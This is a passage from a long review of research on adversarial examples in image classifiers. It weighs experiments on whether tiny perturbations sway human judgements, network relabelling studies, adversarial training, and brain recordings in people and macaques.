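If each participant judged 24 pairs at each strength, 52% amounts to about 12.5 choices in the direction of the perturbation, instead of the 12 expected by chance. Nobody could notice that difference in their own choices, and an experimenter could not detect it in one person. But the average over 389 people includes more than 9,000 judgements, and with that many, a group guessing at random would normally score within about one percentage point of 50%.

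Veerabadran and colleagues point out that inattention pulls scores towards 50%. That cannot explain much of the gap between people and the network. Even if participants ignored the pictures on one trial in five, a score of 52% overall would mean 52.5% on the trials where they paid attention. The researchers put more weight on four differences between people and these networks, none of which their experiments tested:

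- People learn from a much richer visual world than a set of labelled photographs.
- They use vision for many purposes besides naming things.
- They see scenes as separate objects in three-dimensional space.
- Their visual system has connections that run backwards and sideways as well as forwards.

The only account of what the task felt like comes from *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), a summary for general readers. Elsayed and Mozer write that neither picture looks anything like a cat and that participants "typically reported feeling that they were making an arbitrary choice". People can feel this way in a forced choice and still score above chance. The summary does not include how many participants reported this feeling or how strong the perturbations they saw were.

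A score of 52% could arise if people had a real impression on one trial in 25 and guessed on the others, or if every choice leaned very slightly the right way. Confidence ratings would help distinguish these cases. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment with generated pictures, participants marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. An analysis that included these ratings found weak agreement between people and two of the four networks, which the choices alone had not shown. Collecting the same ratings when people choose which of two omelette pictures looks more like a cat would show whether anyone ever felt sure of their choice.

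Searches of arXiv and PubMed found no direct replication of Experiments 2 to 4 by another group. Veerabadran and colleagues have put the participants' responses online, so others can at least check the analysis. Repeating the experiments with new participants would be most useful for the smallest effects, because an unnoticed flaw in the pictures or the procedure could account for a bias of two points.

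### Does the type of network matter?

The networks in the early adversarial-example papers, including GoogLeNet, were mostly convolutional. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture and combines the local results layer by layer, a design loosely modelled on the visual system. Self-attention networks, which came from language processing, cut the picture into patches and can relate every patch to every other at once. This has no obvious counterpart in the eye or the early visual cortex. If people's responses depended on an architecture they share with the network, perturbations from convolutional networks should sway them more than those from self-attention networks.

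In a version of Experiment 4, Veerabadran and colleagues compared an attack built from two convolutional networks with one built from two self-attention networks. All four networks had the same training data and nearly the same accuracy. People followed the convolutional perturbations on 51.5% of trials and the self-attention ones on 52.5%. Both scores were reliably above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. So the convolutional networks' resemblance to the layout of the visual system is probably not the main reason that people and networks agree. Both scores are lower than the average of about 56% in the original Experiment 4, possibly because each attack used two networks instead of six, though the experiments may have differed in other ways too.

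Experiment 5 compared the two attacks directly. Each of 396 people saw two copies of a photograph, both perturbed towards the same class by up to 16 grey levels, but with a different type of network used for each. They chose the copy that looked more like that class. They favoured the self-attention copies by 10 to 13 percentage points, the largest effect in the paper. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, many of which followed contours in the photograph, and people tended to choose the copy with the stronger edges. The two self-attention networks also relied somewhat more on shape and less on texture to classify objects, as people do.

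Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that self-attention networks may represent pictures more as people do. The experiment does not establish this, because it lacks the safeguard that made Experiment 4 convincing. Both copies aimed at the same class, so a participant who preferred the copy with more visible structure would have chosen the self-attention one regardless of the question. The team found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets, but edges can become more visible without changing either. In the version of Experiment 4 where such a preference cancels out, the advantage of self-attention shrank to one point.

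### The crocodile conjecture

A two-point bias in people's choices is very different from a network abandoning the right answer altogether. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) stress this difference in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* A targeted attack on a network can start from any picture and aim at any class. They show a photograph of bananas that a ResNet-50 classifies as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on the perturbation. No pixel changes by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half grey levels.

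They believe that no perturbation within that limit will make a person classify the bananas as a crocodile, and they call this the crocodile conjecture. Their main reason is that people recognise objects largely by shape, and a tiny change to each pixel cannot change an object's outline much. An experiment could persuade them otherwise only if people looked straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and chose between "banana" and "crocodile", with the perturbation held to the same limit.

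Wichmann and Geirhos complain that readers often take the 2018 study as proof that adversarial examples exist for people. The changes in it were about twelve times their limit. Even on unchanged images, people got only about three quarters of the answers right, and they were choosing between similar things, such as two pets or two green vegetables. Wichmann and Geirhos consider these conditions sensible for finding small effects, but too far from normal vision to show much about it.

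Experiments 2 to 4 removed most of those conditions. People could look for as long as they wanted, the changes were as small as two grey levels, and some choices were between things as different as an elephant and a clock. The results still don't refute the conjecture, because the original object was never one of the competing answers. A participant could pick one picture of an omelette as more cat-like and still be sure that both pictures showed an omelette.

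Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how far apart the two findings are. A score of 52% instead of 50% corresponds to a shift of about 0.05 standard deviations in a person's impression. Suppose a crocodile perturbation shifts people's impression of the bananas by the same amount. If hurried viewers wrongly answer "crocodile" 25% of the time without it, they will do so 26.6% of the time with it. If viewers with a clear look make that mistake 1% of the time, the rate rises to about 1.1%. For them to answer "crocodile" half the time, the shift would have to be about 46 times as large. Both teams kept the original object from deciding the answer because the same small shift has far more effect on an evenly balanced choice.

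Wichmann and Geirhos do not say how often people would have to answer "crocodile" for the demonstration to succeed. A rise from 1% to 2% would be a real effect, but presumably not what they have in mind. Failed attempts also cannot prove the conjecture. As they acknowledge, nobody can compute a gradient for a person, so attackers have to use networks as stand-ins, and current networks may not lead them to the perturbation that would affect people most. The choice of stand-in matters. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that perturbations from adversarially trained networks could change what people reported seeing, though these perturbations were well above the crocodile limit. Perturbations from an ordinary network did not push people towards the chosen class.

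Zhou and Firestone had earlier conjectured, seemingly to the contrary, that people will tend to judge that an attack's images resemble the target class if the attack makes visible noise, works on many networks and is aimed at systems that recognise objects as well as people do. Both conjectures can be true, since one omelette can look slightly more like a cat than another without anyone mistaking it for a cat. Experiment 4 suggests that such resemblance can occur with fainter noise than Zhou and Firestone had in mind.

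### From omelettes to the panda

The panda's perturbation was about one grey level, and people responded to perturbations of two, so changes of roughly this size can affect human judgement. But the perturbations in Experiments 2 to 4 differed from the panda's in ways that probably made them more meaningful to people.

Goodfellow's team used one network and one step, and aimed only to make "panda" less likely. Veerabadran and colleagues used six networks and many steps, and for most of their pictures they aimed at a familiar category such as "dog", which covered all 120 of ImageNet's dog breeds. While computing the perturbations, they also kept rotating the picture by up to 30 degrees, shrinking it to as little as half its size and shifting it sideways and up or down, so that the result would not depend on exactly how a participant viewed the screen. A pattern that has to work on several networks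 and from several views is less likely to exploit a quirk of one network at one exact position, and more likely to have something to do with how dogs look.

Elsayed and colleagues had seen hints of this in 2018. They perturbed one picture of a cat towards "dog" using between one and ten networks, and it looked less like a dog to them as they reduced the number. This was an informal impression, and they had chosen the cat because it already looked rather like a dog. The picture also seemed less dog-like when they removed the model of the eye's blur, but the 2023 team could not detect a reliable benefit from including it when they measured people's choices.

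The panda's own speckle may therefore have less effect than the omelettes' perturbations, or none. Suppose it would be as effective as they were at the same strength, and the bias shrank in proportion to the size of the change. People comparing two copies of the panda, one perturbed towards "gibbon" and one towards another animal, would then pick the right copy about 51% of the time. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that bias would need nearly 20,000 judgements, and the people making them would probably feel they were guessing.

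## Experiments on networks: what the perturbation contains

Experiments on networks can show whether a perturbation contains anything typical of its new label, without relying on human vision. In the best-known experiment, researchers trained a new network only on adversarial examples with wrong labels, and it learned to classify ordinary photographs.

### Turning up the speckle

With an ordinary network, amplifying the changes until they are easy to see produces what looks like coloured static, as in the middle panel of the panda figure. A faint gibbon shape could still be hidden in that static, because amplification strengthens everything in the pattern equally.

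Averaging can bring out such a shape, as Menn and colleagues found when they combined perturbations from 270 networks. The noise differs between networks and mostly cancels, while anything the networks share remains. If a shared shape makes up 1% of the energy of each perturbation (the sum of its squared changes), averaging 270 perturbations with unrelated noise divides the noise energy by 270. The shape then makes up about 73% of the remaining energy. A single perturbation could therefore contain a meaningful pattern that nobody would see at any contrast.

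Menn and colleagues also measured how similar the perturbations from different attack methods were on the same image, using a score that is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. Perturbations from one network scored between 0.13 and 0.31, and the averaged ones scored between 0.43 and 0.64.

The part of the averaged pattern that lay on the object reduced accuracy much more than the part on the background. With every change set to about 5 grey levels, the object part alone reduced the average accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%. The background part alone reduced it to between 61% and 69%, though it covered slightly more of the picture. This is good evidence that perturbations can contain readable structure, though in these untargeted attacks the structure came from the original object rather than the new label.

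### Coarse and fine detail

One popular explanation is that networks use fine detail that people overlook. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people's eyesight may not be sharp enough to pick up what the networks respond to, or that their minds may be unable to grasp "high-frequency features" spread across the whole image.

Frequency here means the fineness of a pattern. Any picture can be built by adding up wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to stripes one pixel wide. If every pixel's sign were random, all the waves would have the same energy on average. Waves below a quarter of the highest frequency, both across and down the picture, make up only a sixteenth of the total, so they would hold about 6% of the energy. Anything that looks like static therefore has most of its energy in fine detail. In photographs, most of the energy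 is in the coarse waves.

However, a wave's energy does not measure its effect on the network. Under the linear explanation, a wave changes the network's score according to how closely it aligns with the gradient, and a coarse wave with little energy might align very closely. To find out which waves matter, an experimenter has to separate the coarse and fine parts of a perturbation and test each on the network.

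Two results described earlier count against a purely high-frequency explanation. Elsayed and colleagues computed their perturbations through a blurring step that removed much of the fine detail, and these perturbations still fooled networks. Menn and colleagues recovered large shapes, such as the outline of a shark. An attack on an ordinary network can evidently use coarse patterns too, even when fine static hides them from a viewer.

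### Training on the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of what looks like static is real information about the class. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. For two classes, written as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

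average of *y*·*f*(*x*) > 0

A useful feature is robust if it still agrees, on average, after an attacker has made the worst permitted change *δ* to each image:

average of the lowest value of *y*·*f*(*x* + *δ*) > 0

Suppose a feature averages +1 for gibbons and −1 for pandas. The feature is robust if a permitted change can shift it by at most 0.2. It is useful but non-robust if a permitted change can shift it by 3, because an attacker can then turn a gibbon's +1 into −2. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of feature.

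By definition, a feature is non-robust if a small change reverses it, whether or not people can see the feature. Ilyas and colleagues call such features "incomprehensible to humans", but they did not test people. The 52% result with omelettes suggests that people may respond very slightly to some of them.

The team tested the idea on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, deer and dogs, in four steps:

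1. They trained an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. They perturbed every training photograph until that network gave it the next label on the list. Cats became "deer", deer became "dog", and so on.
3. They relabelled each photograph with its adversarial label. To a person, the "deer" folder now contained nothing but cats.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, unaltered ones with their correct labels.

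The new network classified 43.7% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for random guessing. If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network could have learned only from the visible animals, so it would have labelled ordinary cats "deer" and got almost everything wrong. Its training data contained no deer labelled "deer", so it must have learned to recognise deer from the changes made to photographs of cats.

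In a second version, the team chose each wrong label at random, so the visible animal gave no clue to the label, whereas in the first version it gave a misleading one. Accuracy rose to 63.3%. On ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals, accuracy was 64.4% in the first version and 87.9% in the second. Those scores are harder to judge because "dog" covers 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in the nine groups. Unless the team balanced the groups, a program that always answered "dog" would do well.

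Ilyas and colleagues kept the changes small. They limited the *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Dividing these limits by the square root of the number of pixel values gives a typical change per value of about 2.3 grey levels for CIFAR-10 and 2.0 for ImageNet, around twice the panda's perturbation.

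### Could visible features have leaked in?

A small change can also slightly strengthen a robust feature. A perturbation towards "aeroplane" might make a picture a little bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. A person would barely notice the extra blue, but a network could learn from it if the labels were otherwise random.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this on CIFAR-10. He trained a classifier on the altered photographs, using only ten simple features that he could prove were robust. With random labels, the classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary photographs. Goh compares this with 88%, but that is the ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Guessing would score 10%, so visible features could explain about a quarter of the new network's success above chance, or more if he had used a more flexible classifier. With the labels shifted in a fixed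 order, a classifier using the same features scored only 6.81%, which is below chance.

The fixed order is therefore the stronger test, because the visible features point to the wrong answer. Slightly strengthening the visible features of another class cannot outweigh those of the cat already in the image. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed that version partly to deal with this problem.

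Menn and colleagues offer a different partial explanation. They propose that perturbations contain shapes people could recognise if the noise were removed, and that the new network learns from these shapes. This would make the features more familiar to people than Ilyas and colleagues suggest. But a shape that a very small change can add or remove may still be non-robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, so the two accounts may overlap.

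*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) provides further evidence from an attack on training data. The attacker perturbs every dog photograph towards "cat" before training but keeps the correct label, "dog". A network trained on these photographs then labels ordinary cats "dog", because it has learned to associate the cat features in the perturbations with that label.

### Perturbations with nothing to learn

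A perturbation can also work without any such features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built an attack to leave them out. A standard attack follows the gradient that makes the target network more likely to give the chosen wrong label. Nakkiran added a second aim, which was to keep ten other networks of the same design giving the right label. In symbols, the attack minimises

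*L*(*f*, *x*, wrong label) + average over the ten networks of *L*(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*, right label)

where *L* is a network's error on image *x* for the label named. Anything that makes a cat look more like a deer to networks in general lowers the first term but raises the second. What survives is whatever fools only the network *f*.

He compared this attack with standard PGD on CIFAR-10. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of perturbation, shifting every label to the next one on the list.

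| Attack and limit | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Retrained network's accuracy on correct labels | Retrained network's accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8 grey levels | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8 grey levels | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> of 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

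The last column shows how much the retrained network learned from the visible animals, for example by calling an ordinary cat "deer". With Nakkiran's perturbations, it learned almost entirely from the visible animals. Yet those perturbations fooled the network they targeted just as reliably as the standard ones, so we can't tell from an attack's success whether the perturbation contains features of the new class.

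With the standard attack at 8 grey levels, the retrained network also followed the visible animals more often than the perturbations. Nakkiran's limits were larger than those of Ilyas and colleagues (an *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> size of 2.5 is about 11.5 grey levels per value), and he used 10 steps where they had used 100. How much the network learns from the animal and how much from the perturbation seems to depend on such settings.

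Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the images contain no non-robust features. He made pictures that were either almost black or almost white, with a little noise, and mislabelled one in ten. The two classes were about 2 units apart on his scale, and a simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. He then trained a deep network on the pictures. It was still robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had memorised nearly every training label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. The fragility therefore came from fitting the wrong labels.

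Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the "bugs" would leave those examples behind. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations did not fool other networks, and that other networks could not learn from them. This fits their account of transfer, in which a perturbation fools several networks because they have learned the same non-robust features. In their own test of five network designs, the original attack most often fooled the designs that learned best from the relabelled photographs.

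The panda's perturbation could be of either kind, or a mixture. If other networks also classified the altered photograph as a gibbon, that would suggest the speckle contains something they have all learned about gibbons. If they still classified it as a panda, or gave it various wrong labels, the "gibbon" label would seem more likely to be a quirk of GoogLeNet.

### How general are the features?

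All the networks in the relabelling experiment learned by matching photographs to labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether the features would also help networks that learn without labels. They used three such methods. One teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of a picture as the same picture, another to fill in missing patches, and the third to remove noise.

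The team made one set of training images that preserved only the features used by an ordinary network (non-robust features) and another that preserved only those used by an adversarially trained network (robust features). They trained networks on each set with different methods, added a simple classifier on top, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of that accuracy under every method, while non-robust features kept as little as 31%. On a set of small ImageNet pictures, non-robust features kept 64.5% when the network learned from labels but only 14.1% when it learned by removing noise.

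Adversarial examples followed the same pattern, transferring well between different network designs trained on labels but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that somebody adds to training pictures so that a network learns to associate it with a label.

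The comparison with a backdoor goes too far. A backdoor works only on pictures that carry the mark, but the network in the relabelling experiment succeeded on unaltered photographs, so the features it had learned must occur in ordinary pictures of deer.

The poor results without labels also have a less drastic explanation. A network that learns to fill in missing patches reduces its error mostly by reproducing what is plainly visible. A faint pattern contributes very little to that error, so the network may ignore it even if it helps identify the class. The results still limit the claim about non-robust features. These features are real regularities in photographs, but learning them helps a network trained on labels much more than it helps most other learners, perhaps including people.

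### Networks trained on attacks

An adversarially trained network learns from perturbed images, so it can no longer rely on any feature that the permitted changes can reverse. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues attacked two networks with perturbations of *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> size 0.5. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.25% to zero, and the adversarially trained network's fell from 90.83% to 70.90%. We would expect the second network's lower starting accuracy if adversarial training discards features that are useful on clean images.

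Redgrave and Czajka tried to recover some of that loss by not perturbing the important parts of each picture, such as the bird itself, during training. They report better accuracy on clean photographs than with conventional adversarial training, and equal or better robustness. This fits the idea that some fragile features on the object are useful.

Perturbations made on adversarially trained networks often look like something recognizable. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Tsipras and colleagues observed that the gradients of such networks look more meaningful to people than those of ordinary networks. Gaziv and colleagues cite work by Engstrom, Santurkar and others in which the attacks themselves also seemed to engage human perception. At that stage, both observations were based on how the pictures looked to researchers.

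Ilyas and colleagues used a simple model to explain why this might happen. Suppose two classes of image differ in two measurements. In the first, the class averages lie 1 unit either side of zero, and individual images vary around them with a variance of 1. In the second, the averages lie only 0.1 either side of zero, but the variance is just 0.0025. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by the distance of its averages from zero divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. An attack changes each measurement in proportion to its weight, so it changes almost nothing but the second, where the classes hardly differ, and the result looks like neither class.

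Robust training acts roughly as if it added the same variance to every measurement. If that variance is 1, the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1. The attack now mostly changes the first measurement, in which the two classes visibly differ, and moves the image towards the typical member of the other class. In this example, the angle between the attack direction and the line joining the two class averages falls from about 83 degrees to about 6.

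Menn and colleagues suggest a related reason. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, weights of 3 and −1 give the same score as weights of 1 and 1, so ordinary training does not favour either pair. An attacker who can change the pixels separately can change the score much more with the uneven pair. Training against attacks therefore favours even weights, which removes noise from the gradient and makes whole shapes visible in it.

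### Changing what people report

Gaziv and colleagues tested these impressions on people. They made perturbations using four versions of ResNet50. One had ordinary training, and the other three had trained against perturbations with *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> sizes of up to 1, 3 or 10. The team recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds with no masking pattern before or after it, and asked which of nine kinds of animal was in it. One of the nine was "primate", which includes gibbons, but none covered pandas.

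The untargeted attack only had to move the network away from the right answer. At an *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> size of 30, perturbations from the network trained at level 3 made people answer wrongly about 90% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had little effect.

In the targeted version, the attack aimed at one of the eight other animals. People chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine answers. Perturbations from the ordinary network did not push people towards the target. The team corrected the percentages for inattention, which it estimated from how often each person failed to tell a circle from a triangle.

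The short display does not seem to explain the result, because the untargeted effect was much the same for display times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The result also did not depend on a particular set of starting pictures. People chose the target 55% of the time when the starting pictures were photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time when they were pure noise, although the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some animals.

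The changes were much larger than those in the panda image. The table converts each limit into a typical change per pixel value so that the main experiments can be compared on one scale. Where a limit applies to each value separately, the table gives the largest change allowed instead.

| Perturbation | Reported limit | Grey levels per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Panda | .007 per value, in GoogLeNet's units | About 1 |
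| Ilyas and colleagues, ImageNet | *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> of 3 | 2.0 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> of 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Nakkiran, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | At most 8 |
| Nakkiran, CIFAR-10 | *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> of 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Gaziv and colleagues | *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> of 30 | 20 |

An *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> limit applies to the picture as a whole, so an attacker can change some pixels much more than others. If Gaziv and colleagues' attack changed only a tenth of the pixel values, it could change each of those by about 62 grey levels. That is enough to draw an eye or the edge of a fin where it would have the most effect. The edits are efficient, but a viewer with time to look would certainly notice them.

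These perturbations are still efficient. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart on the same *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> scale, so a budget of 30 can fade one photograph only about 23% of the way into another. When Gaziv and colleagues did this as a control, people chose the second animal no more often than they did for unaltered pictures. The team also estimates that people can still recognise objects under random noise of size 30.

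The comparison with the ordinary network matters most for the panda. At this strength, the ordinary network's perturbations are far above the level at which most people notice a change, so faintness cannot explain why nobody saw the target animal. The test might have missed a slight pull towards the target, because people could name the original animal instead. But with the same size of change and the same kind of participants, perturbations from another network made most people name the chosen animal, so whether people can read a perturbation depends on the network attacked as well as on the viewer.

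### Where the resemblance to people ends

On very small pictures, smaller changes can be enough. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* trained networks to resist changes of up to 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10, and the best one classified 74% of attacked pictures correctly. From a small test in which people judged pictures that had fooled this network, the study estimated that people would get only about 90% of attacked pictures right, because some no longer showed the object their label named. An attack on a network this resistant sometimes succeeds by changing what the picture shows, and the network's answer should not then be counted as a mistake.

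However, adversarially trained networks do not classify images as people do. In the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, a perturbation typically had to be about twice as strong to change people's answers as often as a similar network's. As described earlier, Reznik and colleagues found clear pictures on which robust networks disagreed with one another and no network matched people well.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack by making large, obvious changes to a picture while keeping the network's original, correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network remained completely accurate, with confidence close to 100%, even though the pictures had become coloured noise, with a typical change of about 74 grey levels. A second network, not used in the attack, recognised only 48.5% of them. People also did worse than the attacked network in a pilot test,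 but with only five participants, this is weak evidence about human vision.

Adversarial training did not reduce the success of this attack. It trains a network to keep the same label when a picture changes slightly, but not to drop that label when the object is gone. An adversarially trained network can therefore yield readable perturbations when an attacker pushes it towards a new label, and still label a picture "frog" when a person would see only noise.

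## Recordings from the visual cortex

People's choices show only the end result of visual processing, but recordings from the brain can help show where along the way a perturbation is lost. If it is lost in the eye, the visual cortex should respond no differently to an adversarial perturbation than to random noise of the same size. If it reaches the cortex and later stages filter it out, recordings should show a difference even when the viewer reports none.

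The comparison with noise matters because any visible speckle can change the cortex's response. Ideally, the noise would also match the perturbation's mix of coarse and fine patterns, because a difference in coarseness alone could change the response.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells (neurons) by a few seconds. Each measurement covers a voxel, a block of tissue two or three millimetres wide that contains many thousands of neurons. Single-neuron recording uses fine electrodes in the brain to count the electrical pulses that one neuron or a small cluster fires. It is much more precise in time and place than fMRI, but it samples few neurons and requires surgery, so researchers mostly do it in monkeys.

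### Pictures pushed towards "gibbon"

Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks and humans*, scanned 14 people while they looked at 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects. Each picture appeared in four versions: clean, with Gaussian (random) noise, and altered by each of two attacks on VGG19, an ImageNet network. Both attacks targeted the label "gibbon" and could change each pixel value by up to 48 grey levels. The researchers matched the strength of the Gaussian noise to the attacks by eye, so the alterations were visible but may have differed in size.

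The team used representational similarity analysis. For each brain region, they measured how different the responses were for every pair of pictures, and they did the same for the layers of VGG19. They then correlated the brain's differences with the network's average differences for clean pictures. The correlation was reliably positive in all six regions tested for one attack, and in three for the other, including the first two stages of visual cortex. It was not reliable for Gaussian noise. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual cortex may represent adversarial noise differently from random noise, and that a later stage corrects for it.

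The evidence for this is weak. Clean pictures did not produce a reliable correlation either, though the brain's and the network's responses should be at least as similar for clean pictures as for altered ones. The team also did not test the attacks directly against Gaussian noise, and a result can be significant in one condition and not in another by chance. The correlations among the brain's lists were too small to distinguish the types of noise. Each scanning run contained only one version of the pictures, so changes in alertness between runs could also have affected the comparison.

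One of the attacks may also have consisted largely of random noise. According to the paper, this attack started with random changes of up to 48 grey levels and then took at most 20 steps of one grey level each. The random changes would typically shift a pixel value by about 28 grey levels, more than the targeted steps could.

During the scans, participants pressed a button when two pictures in a row were both animate or both inanimate. Their accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.2% for all four versions, with no reliable difference among them. A task this easy would probably miss a bias as small as the one in the omelette experiments.

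### A visible original outweighs the perturbation

In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks and the Human Brain*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) scanned three people, including one of the researchers. They showed the participants 40 photographs, a perturbed copy of each, and 40 fooling images that AlexNet confidently gave the same labels as the photographs. To make the perturbed copies, they repeatedly added random changes of up to 5 units to every pixel and kept those that made a chosen wrong label more likely. They do not report the total change, but describe the copies as looking similar to the originals with a small amount of added noise.

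In all three people, the perturbed copies produced brain responses much more similar to those for the originals than the fooling images did. This held in all five regions tested, from the first stage of visual cortex to an area that responds to objects. The result fits what people see, since the perturbed copies look like the original objects and the fooling images look like noise.

But the same analysis of AlexNet shows why this result cannot establish that the brain ignored the perturbation. AlexNet misclassified every perturbed copy, yet in every layer its responses to the copies still resembled its responses to the originals more than chance would predict. A perturbation can therefore change a network's answer while leaving its responses similar by this measure. The team also had no pictures with random noise of the same strength, so they could not tell whether the brain responded to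 anything specific to the attack.

The researchers had also made a set of perturbed copies that were much closer to the panda image, with changes the eye could hardly see. They did not show these in the scanner, because presenting two pictures that look the same would be "meaningless for an fMRI experiment". But explaining the panda image requires knowing whether two pictures that look the same produce the same response in the brain.

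### Face neurons in monkeys

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tested much larger changes on two macaques in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*. They recorded from face patches, areas where neurons respond strongly to faces. These patches are in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last main stage of the pathway that recognises objects. The team altered human faces to resemble monkey faces, monkey faces to resemble human ones, and noise patterns to resemble human faces. The typical change ranged from about 14 grey levels per pixel, which was barely perceptible, to 28, which was easy to see.

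To judge whether an alteration had worked, the researchers trained a program to classify unaltered pictures into the two categories using only the neurons' responses. It was about 98% accurate on human and monkey faces. They then gave it the responses to altered pictures and counted how often it chose the category the alteration was meant to produce.

Perturbations computed to fool 14 networks did not work on the neurons in any of the three directions. For example, the program classified 0.6% of the noise patterns perturbed towards "human face" as faces, compared with 0.4% of unaltered noise patterns. By contrast, at the highest strength, blending a noise pattern with a human face succeeded 87% of the time. Perturbations based on a model of the neurons succeeded 81% of the time on noise patterns, but only 19% of the time at turning a human face into a monkey face.

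People had at least a second to look at the same pictures before judging them. They identified up to 64% of the altered human faces as monkeys when the perturbations came from the model of monkey neurons, while perturbations made for networks were again mostly ineffective. So broadly the same kinds of alteration worked on the neurons and on people.

Yuan and colleagues report that, measured in squared pixel differences, people needed over 100 times as much change as networks before half the pictures switched category. In grey levels, the typical change was about 27 for people and 1.4 for the networks when human faces became monkey faces, a ratio of about 19. In the opposite direction, the ratio was about 11. The comparison also favours people, because researchers can attack human brains only through stand-in models.

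These results are good evidence that ordinary network attacks do not make a face neuron respond to one kind of face as if it were another, even when the speckle is plainly visible. They do not rule out a small shift in the neurons' responses, because the main measure counted only changes of category.

### Attacks aimed at the neurons

The clearest evidence that tiny changes can reach high-level visual cortex comes from Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They recorded from 21 sites in the IT cortex of one macaque, each site picking up a small cluster of neurons. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, their perturbations had *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> sizes from 1 to 10, a typical change of about 0.7 to 6.6 grey levels per pixel value. The panda's perturbation, about one grey level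 everywhere, would measure about 1.5 on the same *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> scale.

The team fitted an adversarially trained network to predict how each site would respond. They computed perturbations to change the predicted response as much as possible, showed the clean and altered photographs to the monkey for 100 milliseconds each, and used the results to improve the model. They repeated this over six days. For the smallest perturbations, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

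For site *i*, they defined sensitivity as

average over images *x* of [largest |*r*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x* + *δ*)|] / *σ*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the site's response, *δ* is any perturbation within the size limit, and *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much the site's response normally varies between clean photographs. Dividing by *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> allows a comparison between neurons and the units of a network. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true sensitivity of the IT sites could be higher still, because the researchers had only an approximate model to attack.

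Computed perturbations changed responses in the visual cortex significantly more than Gaussian noise of the same size did, as we would expect if the signal reaches the cortex. This difference appeared with perturbations similar in size to the one added to the panda image, so the eye does not remove every change this small.

The eye may still remove the panda's speckle. Guo and colleagues searched for the patterns that affected neurons most, which favours patterns that get through the eye, whereas the panda's speckle came from an ordinary network with no model of an eye. The signal from fine speckle may also weaken after it leaves the eye. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity*, a modelling study of the first stage of macaque visual cortex, suggests that the visual system resists tiny perturbations partly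 because it does not encode very fine detail.

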